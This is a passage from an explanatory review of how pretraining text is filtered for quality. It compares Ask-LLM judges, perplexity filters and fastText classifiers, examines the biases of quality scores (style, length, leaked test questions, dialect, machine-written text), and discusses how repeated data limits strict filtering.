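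| DSIR | 476M | 87.3 | 81.7 | 39.8 | 33.3 | 65.0 |
| Quality classifier | 797M | 88.7 | 83.6 | 40.5 | 35.0 | 65.4 |
| Ask-LLM (Gemma-7B) | 1.5B | 88.2 | 82.5 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 78.2 |

The 800-million-parameter model trained on data selected by the Gemma-7B judge performed like a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It outscored the model trained on all of C4 on exam questions, BBH and especially question answering, where it led by 5.2 points. On GLUE and SuperGLUE the two models scored the same, and the model trained on the quality classifier's selection scored higher on both benchmarks.

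Ask-LLM also made training faster. With the XL judge and 60% of C4, T5-Large reached the full-data model's final performance 44% sooner on a test of predicting clean text such as news and Wikipedia, 50% sooner on SuperGLUE and 70% sooner on GLUE. But at sampling rates of 60% or more, other methods came close to Ask-LLM in effective size. The judge was most useful for keeping very little text or for doing better than training on the full corpus.

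### Judges and perplexity models of equal size

Gemma-7B has over a hundred times as many parameters as T5-Small, which the perplexity filter in the table uses, so the difference in scorer size might explain part of the gap. The 2024 version of the paper includes a more even comparison, with XL models for both filters and a sampling rate of 20%.

That version measures success by "over-scaling", the share of the gap to the next model size that filtering closes. For T5-Large the next size is T5-XL, and for each test the measure is

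$$100 \cdot \frac{P(\text{Large, selected text}) - P(\text{Large, all of C4})}{P(\text{XL, all of C4}) - P(\text{Large, all of C4})}$$

If T5-Large scores 40 on a test after training on the whole corpus and 43 after training on the filtered data, and T5-XL scores 50, filtering has closed 30% of the gap between the two models. The team averaged this percentage over all the tests. A negative figure means filtering made the model worse.

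Sachdeva and colleagues found that Ask-LLM closed 33% of the gap between T5-Large and T5-XL, while the perplexity filter scored −32.7% on the same metric, called over-scaling. The differences in the underlying scores are less dramatic. The Ask-LLM model led by 8.1 points on question answering and 5.5 on MMLU, but the two models tied on reasoning, and the perplexity model led by 0.9 points on BBH. Over-scaling can exaggerate small differences on tests where T5-XL barely beats T5-Large, because it divides by the gap between their scores.

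Larger judges gave a bigger advantage when the team trained T5-Large than when it trained T5-Small, whereas perplexity filters showed no such trend. Still, the Base judge beat perplexity filters of every size at most sampling rates. T5-Base is smaller than T5-Large, so a judge can apparently choose useful text for a model larger than itself. This is encouraging for self-curation, although the judge had been instruction-tuned and the perplexity models had not.

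### Why the two filters choose different documents

A perplexity filter favours repetitive pages and rejects some good ones on rare topics. According to Sachdeva and colleagues, it can also keep pages of unanswered questions, because such questions are easy to predict. In all three cases, a model judge can assess the page by its content if it is capable enough to recognise what is there.

The paper shows 31 documents with their percentiles under each filter, where 100 is the top of the ranking. One consists of four questions that read like song lyrics, beginning "That I don't make you happy?" The XL perplexity model ranked it at the 97th percentile and the XL judge at the 2nd. Every perplexity model ranked a description of the Disknet, a networking device for the Amiga home computer, in the bottom 4%, but the largest judge ranked it at the 98th percentile.

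The examples of repetition are less convincing. One is a page of mostly question marks, apparently left over from a failed conversion of foreign text. All the judges put it in the bottom 1%, but the largest perplexity model also ranked it low, at the 19th percentile. A filter that kept the lowest-perplexity 20% of the corpus would have rejected the page whichever of the five perplexity models it used. A filter that kept 40% would have let it through if it used the smallest model, which put the page at the 69th percentile.

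The judges also make mistakes. The largest judge ranked a text above the 99th percentile even though it merely repeats the reference for a single journal article in three citation formats. The smallest judge put the Disknet page in the bottom 1% and a list of football transfer videos at the 95th percentile, while the largest ranked the Disknet page high and the list low. The team chose the examples by their Ask-LLM scores and interpreted them by eye, so they illustrate how the filters differ but can't show how often each error occurs.

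Sachdeva and colleagues compared rankings over a much larger set of 500,000 documents, using Kendall's tau. Tau between the XL judge and the XL perplexity model was 0.03, so they ordered just over half of all pairs the same way, about what chance would give. No judge had a tau above 0.08 with any perplexity model, whereas perplexity models of different sizes agreed closely with each other, with values from 0.63 to 0.84.

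Sachdeva and colleagues conclude that the prompt adds information that perplexity lacks, and call reasoning and context "crucial ingredients". The correlation alone is weak support for this. A near-zero correlation shows that two filters measure different things, but not which of them measures quality, and the judges hardly agreed with each other either. Flan-T5-XL and XXL had the highest correlation of any two judges, at 0.42, which means they ranked 71% of pairs in the same order. Flan-T5-Large had a correlation of 0.01 with XL and −0.11 with XXL.

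More surprisingly, judges that disagreed so much selected data that produced models of similar ability. The researchers suggest that a model's performance depends on the training set as a whole and not on individual documents. C4 may hold far more than 18 billion tokens of good text, so two judges can choose different tenths of it that are both good. A strong correlation between two sets of scores, above about 0.8, is therefore an easily computed sign that they will give similar results, but a weak correlation is little evidence either way.

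These judges may also be unusually erratic. In the multilingual comparison described earlier, scores from larger and newer judges (Gemma, Llama and Mistral) had a rank correlation of 0.83.

### How fair the perplexity baseline was

All ten perplexity filters in the Ask-LLM experiment keep the documents with the lowest perplexity. Marion and colleagues had found this part of the range to be the worst, especially with large reference models. A larger scorer may therefore make such a filter worse, so the comparison between XL models may not have been fair to perplexity filtering, even though the models were the same size.

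The perplexity filter's results support the same conclusion, because it did worse than random sampling. At a sampling rate of 10%, a random sample of C4 gave an effective size of 713 million, against 301 million for the perplexity filter. At 20%, random sampling scored −6.5% on over-scaling and the perplexity filter scored −32.7%. A large win over this filter is therefore little evidence of how model judgement would compare with a well-designed perplexity filter.

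Random sampling is a better baseline, and it is surprisingly hard to beat. Sachdeva and colleagues cite a computer vision benchmark in which only three of 15 selection methods beat it. Ask-LLM beat it overall, but with the XL judge at 20%, most of the advantage came from question answering, where the Ask-LLM model scored 77.1 and the model trained on a random sample scored 70.1. On MMLU the scores were 43.6 and 43.3, and on BBH random sampling was 1.8 points ahead. The Gemma judge at 10% had a broader lead over random sampling, of 2.4 points on MMLU, 3.5 on BBH and 6.7 on question answering.

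A different problem is that the Flan-T5 judges had been instruction-tuned on a large collection of tasks and answers that the plain T5 models had never seen. This was almost unavoidable, because a judge has to be able to answer a question, but it means that the gain may come from the extra training as well as from asking the model for its judgement. A perplexity filter that used Flan-T5 would have helped to separate the two effects, but the 22 methods don't include one.

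The team also fine-tuned its new models on Flan before testing them on question answering. Judges trained on Flan may have favoured text that suits such tests, just as other filters can favour text that resembles benchmarks. This can't easily explain the whole effect, because Gemma-7B, a judge from another model family, also gave a large gain.

T5 is an encoder-decoder, in which one part of the network processes the input and another generates the output. Nearly all large language models today are decoder-only, meaning that a single network processes the text and generates its continuation. Sachdeva and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only encoder-decoders, only C4 and only fine-tuned models. They point to Google's use of a variant of Ask-LLM for Gemma 3 as a sign that it works for decoder-only models, but this is not a controlled comparison.

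### The DataComp-LM comparison

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested Ask-LLM and perplexity filtering on decoder-only models in *DataComp-LM*. Their benchmark, DCLM, gives every participant the same pool of web text and the same training recipe, so differences in results should come from the data. To compare the filters, the team trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens.

The team evaluated the models on 22 tests without fine-tuning and rescaled each score so that 0 meant guessing and 100 meant perfect answers. On a test with four options per question, 25% correct gives a score of 0, and 62.5% gives 50. The Core score is the average over these 22 tests. An Extended score covers 53 tests, some of which are too hard to give a clear signal for small models.

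| Filter | Core | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and deduplication only | 27.5 | 14.6 |
| Classifier on text embeddings | 27.2 | 14.0 |
| Ask-LLM | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| Perplexity | 29.0 | 15.0 |
| Top-k average logits | 29.2 | 14.7 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 | 15.4 |

Ask-LLM improved the Core score by 1.1 points over text filtered only by rules and deduplication, but slightly lowered the Extended score. Perplexity filtering beat Ask-LLM on both scores, as did top-k average logits, a closely related measure of how confident a model is in its top guesses for each word. A fastText classifier, the simplest model in the table, did best.

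The 0.4-point difference between perplexity and Ask-LLM is too small to rank them. Li and colleagues say they could not sufficiently explore how much results vary between runs, but two of their baselines give some idea. These models were trained on different samples of much the same unfiltered text, and their Core scores differed by 0.3 points (27.5 and 27.8). More importantly, Ask-LLM's large lead over perplexity filtering in the Ask-LLM experiment did not appear here.

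Differences between the perplexity filters probably explain most of this. Both teams kept the text with the lowest perplexity, but this selected very different text because their reference models had different training data. Li and colleagues trained theirs, which had 154 million parameters, on Wikipedia, books and academic papers, so low perplexity meant that a page resembled edited prose, much as in CCNet. The T5 models were trained on C4, the same corpus they were filtering, so low perplexity meant that a page was typical of the web, which is a much poorer sign of quality.

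Li and colleagues also used a different judge, replacing Flan-T5 with Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and cut documents off after 1,024 tokens. They wrote a new prompt with four criteria, one of which was whether a text teaches how to do tasks such as writing letters or poems. The prompt told the judge to answer "yes" if a text met most of the criteria, so a harmful page could in principle pass, whereas the original prompt strictly excludes harmful content. The team tried several models, lengths and prompts on a small scale and chose the best, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the result.

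The starting corpus may also have mattered. The DCLM pool had been filtered with stricter rules than C4 and thoroughly deduplicated, so it probably had less junk left for a judge to remove. In a separate test, 7-billion-parameter models scored 36.9 on Core when trained on RefinedWeb, the corpus whose rules DCLM copied, and 34.2 when trained on C4. Better starting text is harder for any filter to improve, and in the AutoData experiments, filters that used a single score did worse than random sampling on an already curated corpus.

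### Why a simple classifier did best

Ask-LLM far outperformed the quality classifier in the T5 experiment, but the fastText classifier beat Ask-LLM in DataComp-LM. These results may not conflict, because the two studies trained their classifiers to recognise different text. Sachdeva and colleagues trained theirs to recognise Wikipedia and books. Li and colleagues used 200,000 examples of instructions and explanations, half from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and half from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple language.

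The choice of training data for the classifier had a large effect. With 7-billion-parameter models, the classifier trained on instructions and explanations gave a Core score of 41.0, compared with 35.7 for versions trained on Wikipedia and 37.5 for versions trained on a mixture like the one used for GPT-3. The same training recipe without any classifier gave 38.3, so selecting Wikipedia-like pages was worse than not filtering further. Consistent with this, Sachdeva and colleagues had found their own Wikipedia-and-books classifier roughly level with the full corpus, at 797 million against 800 million.

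A fastText classifier can therefore be better or worse than a judge, depending on the examples it is trained on. Someone has to choose those examples, and it is hard to tell in advance which will work best. Few people would have guessed that Reddit posts would be better examples of good text than encyclopedia articles.

Seo and colleagues trained such a classifier on the same kinds of examples and inspected the texts it ranked highest and lowest. It gave some well-written news text a 0% probability of being high-quality, and some meaningless scripts 100%. They suspect that it had learned to recognise the question-and-answer format and to mistake nonsense for program code. A filter can thus raise average scores while making errors that no human reader would, although their classifier may not have behaved exactly like the original.

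Ask-LLM cost too much for Li and colleagues to test at a larger scale, but they compared their DCLM corpus with FineWeb-Edu, which was filtered by a classifier trained on Llama-3-70B's scores. Models with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 280 billion tokens, scored 50.8% on MMLU with DCLM and 37.3% with FineWeb-Edu. The corpora differ in more than their filters, so the gap does not measure the value of the judge alone.

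The result also depends on how the test scores answers. The software that produced these figures compares the probabilities of the answer letters. When Li and colleagues used a program that compares the probabilities of the full answers, the two models did about equally well on MMLU. A newer comparison by Reflection AI, from 2026, favoured model judgement. Its small classifier, trained on a language model's decisions, selected better text than DCLM's. The company was testing its own product, but the result suggests that the ranking in the DataComp-LM table is not fixed.

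### Better perplexity filters

The best case for perplexity comes from *Perplexed by Perplexity* (Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues, 2024). Max Marion, who led the earlier study of perplexity bands, was a co-author. The team asked whether a small model could choose text for a much larger one, and whether the answer depended on the mixture of sources in the corpus. They determined which part of the perplexity range to keep for each corpus, rather than assuming that predictable text is good.

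Ankner and colleagues used a 125-million-parameter reference model to prune training data, which raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model by up to 2.04 points over training without pruning. The model trained on pruned data also matched the unpruned baseline in up to about 31% fewer steps. Pruning still helped when the model trained for longer than is usual for its size, and when data was so scarce that some of it had to be repeated.

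These results are hard to reconcile with the view that perplexity filters do worse than random selection. The filtering also took little computation, because a 125-million-parameter model needs about one fifty-sixth as much per token as a 7-billion-parameter judge. Ask-LLM saved more training time, 44 to 70%, but those figures come from different models, data and tests, so they can't be compared directly with the 31%.

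Seo and colleagues later followed Ankner's procedure at a smaller scale. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models for about 6 billion tokens on text from Dolma, an open corpus made up mostly of web pages. Their perplexity filter kept the half of the text with perplexity nearest the median. Averaged over 20 tests, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, models scored 8.22 with the perplexity filter, 7.56 with DSIR, 7.09 with a fastText classifier and 5.78 without further filtering. With the team's own word-frequency filter, the score was 9.20.

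The advantage was not reliable, however. With 137-million-parameter models, the perplexity filter scored 5.26, below both DSIR and fastText. With the larger model, it scored 7.91 on symbolic problems such as arithmetic and simple algorithms, compared with 13.22 for unfiltered text. The filter may have removed code and mathematics because they are unlike most of the corpus. All the scores are so close to chance that small differences mean little. The fastText classifier also again used Wikipedia and books as its examples, which Li and colleagues had found to be a poor choice.

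Seo and colleagues left Ask-LLM out of this comparison and used the perplexity filter in its place. They justified this with the DataComp-LM table, in which perplexity was ahead by 0.4 points, but that difference may be noise.

No published experiment seems to have compared a model's judgement with a middle-band perplexity filter on the same corpus, using a modern decoder-only model and enough training to detect a difference. Such an experiment would also need several runs per filter and a perplexity model trained on carefully chosen text. Until someone runs one, the claim that model judgement is generally better than perplexity has little support.

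The experiments suggest that a model's judgement of human-written text carries information about how useful the text is for training. Ask-LLM beat random sampling in the T5 experiment and improved the main score in DataComp-LM. It was far better than selecting the text with the lowest perplexity under a model trained on the same web corpus, but about equal to selecting the text with the lowest perplexity under a model trained on edited prose. Its advantage over random sampling ranged from a gain that seemed equivalent to doubling the model's size to about one point on a 100-point scale, so the benefit probably depends heavily on the starting corpus, the judging model and the tests.

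## What the quality score rewards besides quality

A judge's score helps a developer find useful text, but tone, length, subject, dialect and resemblance to an exam question can also raise or lower it, even though they have little to do with what a new model could learn from a page. Most experiments on these effects test small classifiers trained to imitate the judges rather than the judges themselves, so it isn't always clear whether a bias came from the judge or the classifier.

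### Writing style

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tests how style alone affects quality scores. Qwen2.5-72B rewrote 100,000 random FineWeb pages as Wikipedia-style articles, with instructions to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. Three distilled classifiers, the one behind FineWeb-Edu and two that Nvidia released, then scored both versions.

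| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that newly passed a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | about 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | about 5% |

These shares are large, because few pages pass in the first place. FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens.

One of the pages was a customer's review of a chocolate and rose tea. The rewritten version has a heading and refers to "the user" instead of "I", but contains the same remarks about steeping times and sweetness. Its FineWeb-Edu score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3 and would get it into the corpus. The score of a blogger's invitation to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. The score of a lesson plan on binary code, which was already 4.17, hardly changed.

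Some of this rise follows from the rubric, which gives points for coherence and a clear, consistent style. Orderly prose may also be easier to learn from, and other developers have rewritten web text in this style to improve their training data. But the score is supposed to measure educational value, and the tea review did not become more educational. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also point out that anyone could use the same trick to slip propaganda into training corpora.

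To find the source of the bias, the researchers had three people score each of 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu rubric. Their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama-3.1-70B, a newer version of the judge that FineWeb-Edu used. Part of the bias therefore comes from the judge, not from the classifier that imitates it. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pages, because the researchers chose pages whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting.

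### Length and resemblance to trusted text

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) examined what the older kind of classifier learns from its trusted reference set. They filtered the open web corpus RedPajama-V2 using several reference sets, including OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with machine-written answers.

The texts in OpenOrca are shorter than most web pages, and the classifier trained on them gave shorter documents higher scores. The team tried changing which OpenOrca texts the classifier saw, but the bias remained until they chose web examples similar in length to the reference texts. A classifier trained on a different reference set, KnowledgePile, didn't have this bias.

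Other classifiers favour longer pages instead. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found in *AboutMe* that longer pages scored higher under every model-based filter they tested except one that used Wikipedia perplexity, even though length was not an explicit criterion in these filters. Distilled classifiers may also score a long article by its opening, since the three that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested can read only 512 tokens at a time.

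Developers usually assume that a reference-set classifier finds web pages like the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues show that this is only partly true. An ideal classifier gives document *x* the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where the two probabilities describe how common such a document is in the reference set and on the web. Suppose that tutorials make up 10% of the reference set and 5% of the web, while worked proofs make up 2% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web. A tutorial scores 0.10 / 0.15, or 0.67, and a proof scores 0.02 / 0.021, or 0.95. The filter ranks proofs above tutorials, although tutorials are five times as common in the reference set. A strict cut-off would leave a corpus full of proofs, which looks quite unlike the set it was meant to imitate.

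The team saw this effect when they trained models of 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC test, generally rose. But for most reference sets, the models at first got better at predicting the reference text and then got worse. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web data.

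They also tested whether filtered text could be better than the reference set. Reference sets are normally too small to train on, so they made a large one from the top fifth of the web corpus, as ranked by the OpenOrca classifier. They then trained a second classifier using this set as its reference and kept the top 1% of web text. A model trained on the large reference set reached 50.1% accuracy, while one trained on the second selection reached 53.8%. Because the reference set was itself filtered web text, the result shows that a second, stricter round of filtering improved on the first, but not that web pages can be better training data than a hand-picked collection.

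Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that these filters work mainly by removing bad text. If the same is true of judges, a judge only needs to be good at recognising junk, not the best pages. This might help explain why the Ask-LLM judges selected data that produced similar models even though they ranked documents very differently. All of them put the page of stray question marks in the bottom 1%.

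The team also tried a stricter definition of quality, which counts one corpus as cleaner than a second if a model trained on the first predicts text from the second better than a model trained on the second does. Corpora containing less scrambled text mostly counted as cleaner than those containing more. But when corpora were sorted by classifier score, text with middling scores was better training data than the top 5%, even for predicting the top 5%. The researchers therefore see the score as a way to match the training data to the tests rather than as a general measure of quality.

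### Test questions in the corpus

Matching data to tests becomes a problem when the corpus contains the tests. People post exam questions and answers online, and crawlers collect them. If a filter ranks these pages highly, filtering will expose the model to more of the answers, and its higher test scores will look like the result of better data.

*Gaperon* measured how highly four classifiers rank documents containing test questions. It hid 35 questions among 99,965 FineWeb pages, each as a separate document with its answer. Fifteen came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and ten from GPQA (very difficult science questions). The DCLM classifier ranked every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5% of the 100,000 documents. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also ranked test questions highly, though less consistently.

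Suppose a crawl of a trillion tokens contains 100 pages of leaked test questions. A random sample of 50 billion tokens would include five of them on average. If a developer instead keeps the 50 billion tokens that a filter scores highest, and the filter ranks all the leaked pages in the top 5%, the training data includes all 100, which makes leaked questions 20 times as common as in the random sample. FineWeb-Edu's threshold keeps about 9% of the text, so it could make them at most about 11 times as common.

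Real corpora provide some evidence of this. The team found the exact wording of 24% of MMLU questions in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers used the DCLM classifier. The figure was 1% for its predecessor, OLMo 1, which used a different classifier. Both figures are rough, because the search missed reformatted questions and counted generic ones such as "Which of the following statements is true?"

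How much this raised models' scores is less clear. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest of MMLU. But so did one of the *Gaperon* models, which had different training data, so the matched questions may just be easier or more widely copied. Nobody seems to have filtered a corpus, removed the leaked questions, and measured how much of the gain remained.

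The fourth classifier, the team's own, did not noticeably favour test questions. It was also trained on a language model's labels, but the prompt for those labels listed accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness as criteria, and did not mention teaching. A language-model judge therefore doesn't have to favour test questions, but one prompted to look for school material probably will, because a solved exam question is school material.

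### Subjects, people and dialects

A filter that favours certain subjects also favours the people who write about them. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz scored 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and found large differences, with science near the top. This is unsurprising for an educational filter, but it is a drawback for a developer whose model will be used in a low-scoring field.

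In *AboutMe*, Lucy and colleagues studied who wrote the pages being filtered. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used software to extract each owner's interests, occupation and location, and ran ten filters on another page from the same site. Five filters scored quality by resemblance to a reference corpus, one applied fixed rules, and four detected whether a page was in English. None asked a language model to judge the pages.

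If quality scores were unrelated to occupation, removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages would remove about 10% of each occupation's pages. A classifier modelled on the one for GPT-3 removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 23% of estate agents' pages. It placed 38% of news correspondents' pages in the top-scoring tenth. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, but the relationship was weak. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the filters kept more pages by individuals than by organizations, whose pages were often short and repetitive.

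Location mattered most for the language detectors. One detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe, partly because some of these pages mixed English with another language and because detectors misclassified English text full of foreign names.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) compared how 16 filters, including ones based on language models, scored African American Language and White Mainstream English. African American Language is the variety of English used by many African Americans, and one of its features is "be" for habitual actions, as in "He be driving". Thirteen of the filters were more likely to keep the White Mainstream English text.

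Six of the 16 scores came from language models' judgement: Ask-LLM, the FineWeb-Edu classifier, and QuRating's four questions. Two of the three scores that did not favour mainstream English were classifiers trained on Wikipedia, so at least five of the six model-based scores did favour it. The corpora show a similar pattern. Software classified about 0.03% of FineWeb's documents as African American Language, but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's, a thirtyfold drop.

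However, the detector was unreliable. Native speakers checked C4 documents that it had given a probability above 0.9, and found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the documents it selected were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which any good filter should reject. The comparison of the 16 filters used documents with a probability of at least 0.8, so it probably included many such lists. These documents were also about a third shorter on average than the mainstream ones. The filters probably penalise the dialect, but the experiment doesn't separate this from the effects of junk and length.

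### Why a biased filter can still help

A filter can have all these faults and still improve the average model. Suppose that a page's score is the sum of its real usefulness *q* and a bias *b*, such as a bonus for sounding like Wikipedia. If the two are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ with subscripts *q* and *b*, then filtering raises the average usefulness of the corpus by

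$$\Delta q = \frac{i\,\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2}}$$

where *i* depends only on the sampling rate and is about 1.75 when the filter keeps the top 10%. With no bias, usefulness rises by 1.75 standard deviations. If the bias varies as much between pages as usefulness does, the gain is still 1.24 standard deviations, or 71% of what a perfect filter would achieve. But the average bias also rises by 1.24 standard deviations, so the corpus comes to sound much more like Wikipedia.

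The net effect of quality filtering in experiments is usually good. In the ARC-Easy tests by Nait Saada and colleagues, stricter filtering generally helped, although with a reference set of mathematical pages, accuracy fell again past a certain strictness. The *Gaperon* team trained four 1.5-billion-parameter models on 50 billion tokens each. Training on FineWeb-Edu or on the top 10% of pages under the team's own classifier gave the best average results on five English tests, ahead of training on unfiltered text.

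The success of the team's own filter is useful evidence because the filter did not favour test questions, which makes its gain harder to attribute to leaks. But the advantage did not last in the full-size models, which lagged behind others on the usual tests even though a language-model judge preferred their text. The team had changed much besides the filter, so this doesn't show that the filter was at fault.

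A higher average test score also doesn't show that the model still works well for people whose writing the filter removes. The common tests contain almost no African American Language and few questions about home inspection, so a developer who relies on them would not notice if a model became worse at either.

### Machine-written text

If judges favour machine-written text, filters will let more of it into corpora just as it is spreading across the web. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) estimates that at least 20.9% of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026 consist mostly of machine-generated prose, up from 2.0% in late 2022. The estimate covers only sites with at least 15 pages of English prose that had passed a rule-based quality filter, so it describes the kind of text that a judge would score.

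There is good evidence that some judges prefer machine-written text in other settings. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, took 100 news articles, each with one summary by a person and four by different language models. Two Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters compared the summaries in pairs, with each pair presented in both orders. A summary's preference score was the probability the judge assigned to choosing it.

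Self-preference is the judge's average preference for its own summaries minus its average preference for the others, so zero means no self-preference. It was 0.258 for the smaller model and 0.238 for the larger one. Both judges preferred machine summaries to human ones by a much wider margin, 0.558 for the smaller and 0.620 for the larger. Each pair's two scores add up to 1, so the average over all the summaries is 0.5. Given that average and the margins, the human summaries scored about 0.05 on average with the smaller judge and less than 0.01 with the larger one, which almost never chose them.

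Schaffelder and Gatt had no independent measure of which summaries were better, so part of the gap may reflect real quality. After fine-tuning on human-written answers, self-preference fell to −0.013 in the smaller model and 0.060 in the larger one, a bigger drop than after fine-tuning on machine-written answers. The smaller model's preference for machine text also vanished, but the larger model's only fell to 0.498. The fine-tuning may not have fixed even the smaller model's judgement, because it now chose every writer's summaries about half the time, as a judge that picked at random would.

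One possible cause is that machine-written text is easy for models to predict. On a set of answers to everyday questions, the smaller Llama model had a median perplexity of 1.32 for its own text, 2.60 for text by other models of similar size, and 7.04 for human text. A filter that kept the lowest-perplexity text would strongly favour machine writing. A judge might not do the same, because Ask-LLM scores were almost unrelated to perplexity on C4, which is mostly human writing.

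Classifiers can also learn the preference from their examples. Half of the DCLM classifier's examples of good text came from OpenHermes 2.5. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that this collection is synthetic. The classifier therefore learned what good text looks like partly from a language model's answers to questions.

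There seems to be no published test of whether pre-training filters pass AI-written pages more often than human-written ones. The closest is the Wikipedia-style experiment, in which text scored higher on average in all 26 subject areas after a language model, Qwen, rewrote it. But the rewriting changed both the style and the authorship, and either could have raised the scores. A control group of pages rewritten by people in the same style would have separated the two effects.

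Much of the material for a direct test already exists. To train their detector, He and Govindan took 1,172 websites archived in 2014 and had language models briefly describe each page, then write a new page from the description alone. Any detail missing from the description is either missing from the new page or invented. If a judge scored the new pages above the originals, it would be rewarding fluent prose over information. For another 328 sites, the models only polished the original text. Scoring those pages too would help show how much of the effect came from style.

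## How the value of filtering changes with compute and the supply of text

A strict filter raises the average quality of a corpus by discarding most of it. This does no harm when a developer has far more text than the model can train on. But if the filtered corpus is shorter than the training run, the model has to train on the same text more than once. Suppose a developer has a trillion tokens and enough compute to train on two trillion. The model would train on the full corpus twice, but if a filter kept only the best tenth, it would train on those 100 billion tokens 20 times. Whether the filter helps depends on how much better the best tenth is and how quickly text loses its value with repetition.

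### What a repeated token is worth

An epoch is one complete pass through the training text. To measure how much later epochs help, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on subsets of C4. They compared the models by loss, which is the average in the exponent of the perplexity formula. Lower loss is better. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion tokens.

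They fitted a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as *U* tokens read once and then repeated *R* times:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

The estimated value of *R*\* was about 15. At that value, four epochs of 100 billion tokens are worth about 372 billion fresh tokens, 20 epochs are worth about 1.18 trillion, and no number of epochs is worth more than 1.6 trillion. In the example above, the developer would choose between 1.18 trillion effective tokens of the best text and 1.97 trillion of average text.

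Newer measurements suggest that repeated text loses value sooner than the older formula predicts. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that a token in the second epoch was worth 87 to 102% of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four or five epochs when models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. The older formula puts that point at about 25 epochs. It also can't represent harm from repetition, yet about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text. With a fixed corpus, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion.

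### Looser thresholds for longer runs

If good text becomes less useful each time it is repeated, the best filter should keep more text as training gets longer. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, showed this with models that match images to captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and a common filter that keeps 10% of them. When the models trained on 128 million samples, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5%. Beyond about 450 million samples, when a model trained on the filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times, the unfiltered pool gave better results.

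With a different ranking method, their fitted curves showed the top 10% of pairs working best for runs of up to 100 million samples, the top 20% for runs of up to 350 million, and the top 30% for longer runs. The top 10% was the most useful at first, but after four epochs, another pass over it helped less than a first pass over the pairs ranked between the top 30% and 40%.

Image models routinely train for 30 or 40 epochs, so these numbers don't apply to text, but the pattern does. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) ranked web text with the DCLM classifier and mixed the best of it with unfiltered text. The top 5% gave the lowest loss in short runs, but the top 10% did better after about 5 billion training tokens. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%, which contained only 26 million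 tokens. They measured loss on the classifier's own examples of good text, which should have favored the strictest filter.

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares RefinedWeb, a corpus filtered by rules, with DCLM-Baseline, the tenth of RefinedWeb that the DCLM classifier scores highest. Ten epochs of the smaller corpus gave better results than one epoch of the larger, provided that the team increased weight decay, a setting that pulls a network's weights towards zero and discourages memorization. A model with 12.6 billion parameters, trained on 252 billion tokens, scored 48.9 on the Core tests after ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline with the usual weight decay, and 52.3 with twice as much. A single epoch of fresh DCLM-Baseline text gave a score of 55.0, so repetition still lowered the score.

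However, this comparison used the less strictly filtered corpus for only one epoch. Fang and colleagues expected that a few passes over RefinedWeb would beat many passes over DCLM-Baseline if data were much scarcer than compute.

### Training on the unfiltered crawl

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took this reasoning to its limit and asked which corpus would give the best model if compute were no object. For a corpus *D*, they looked for

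$$L^{*}(D) = \min_{M,N}\ \ell(D, M, N)$$

where *M* is the number of parameters, *N* is the number of training steps and ℓ is the loss of the resulting model. In practice, they tried many combinations until the loss stopped improving or they ran out of compute.

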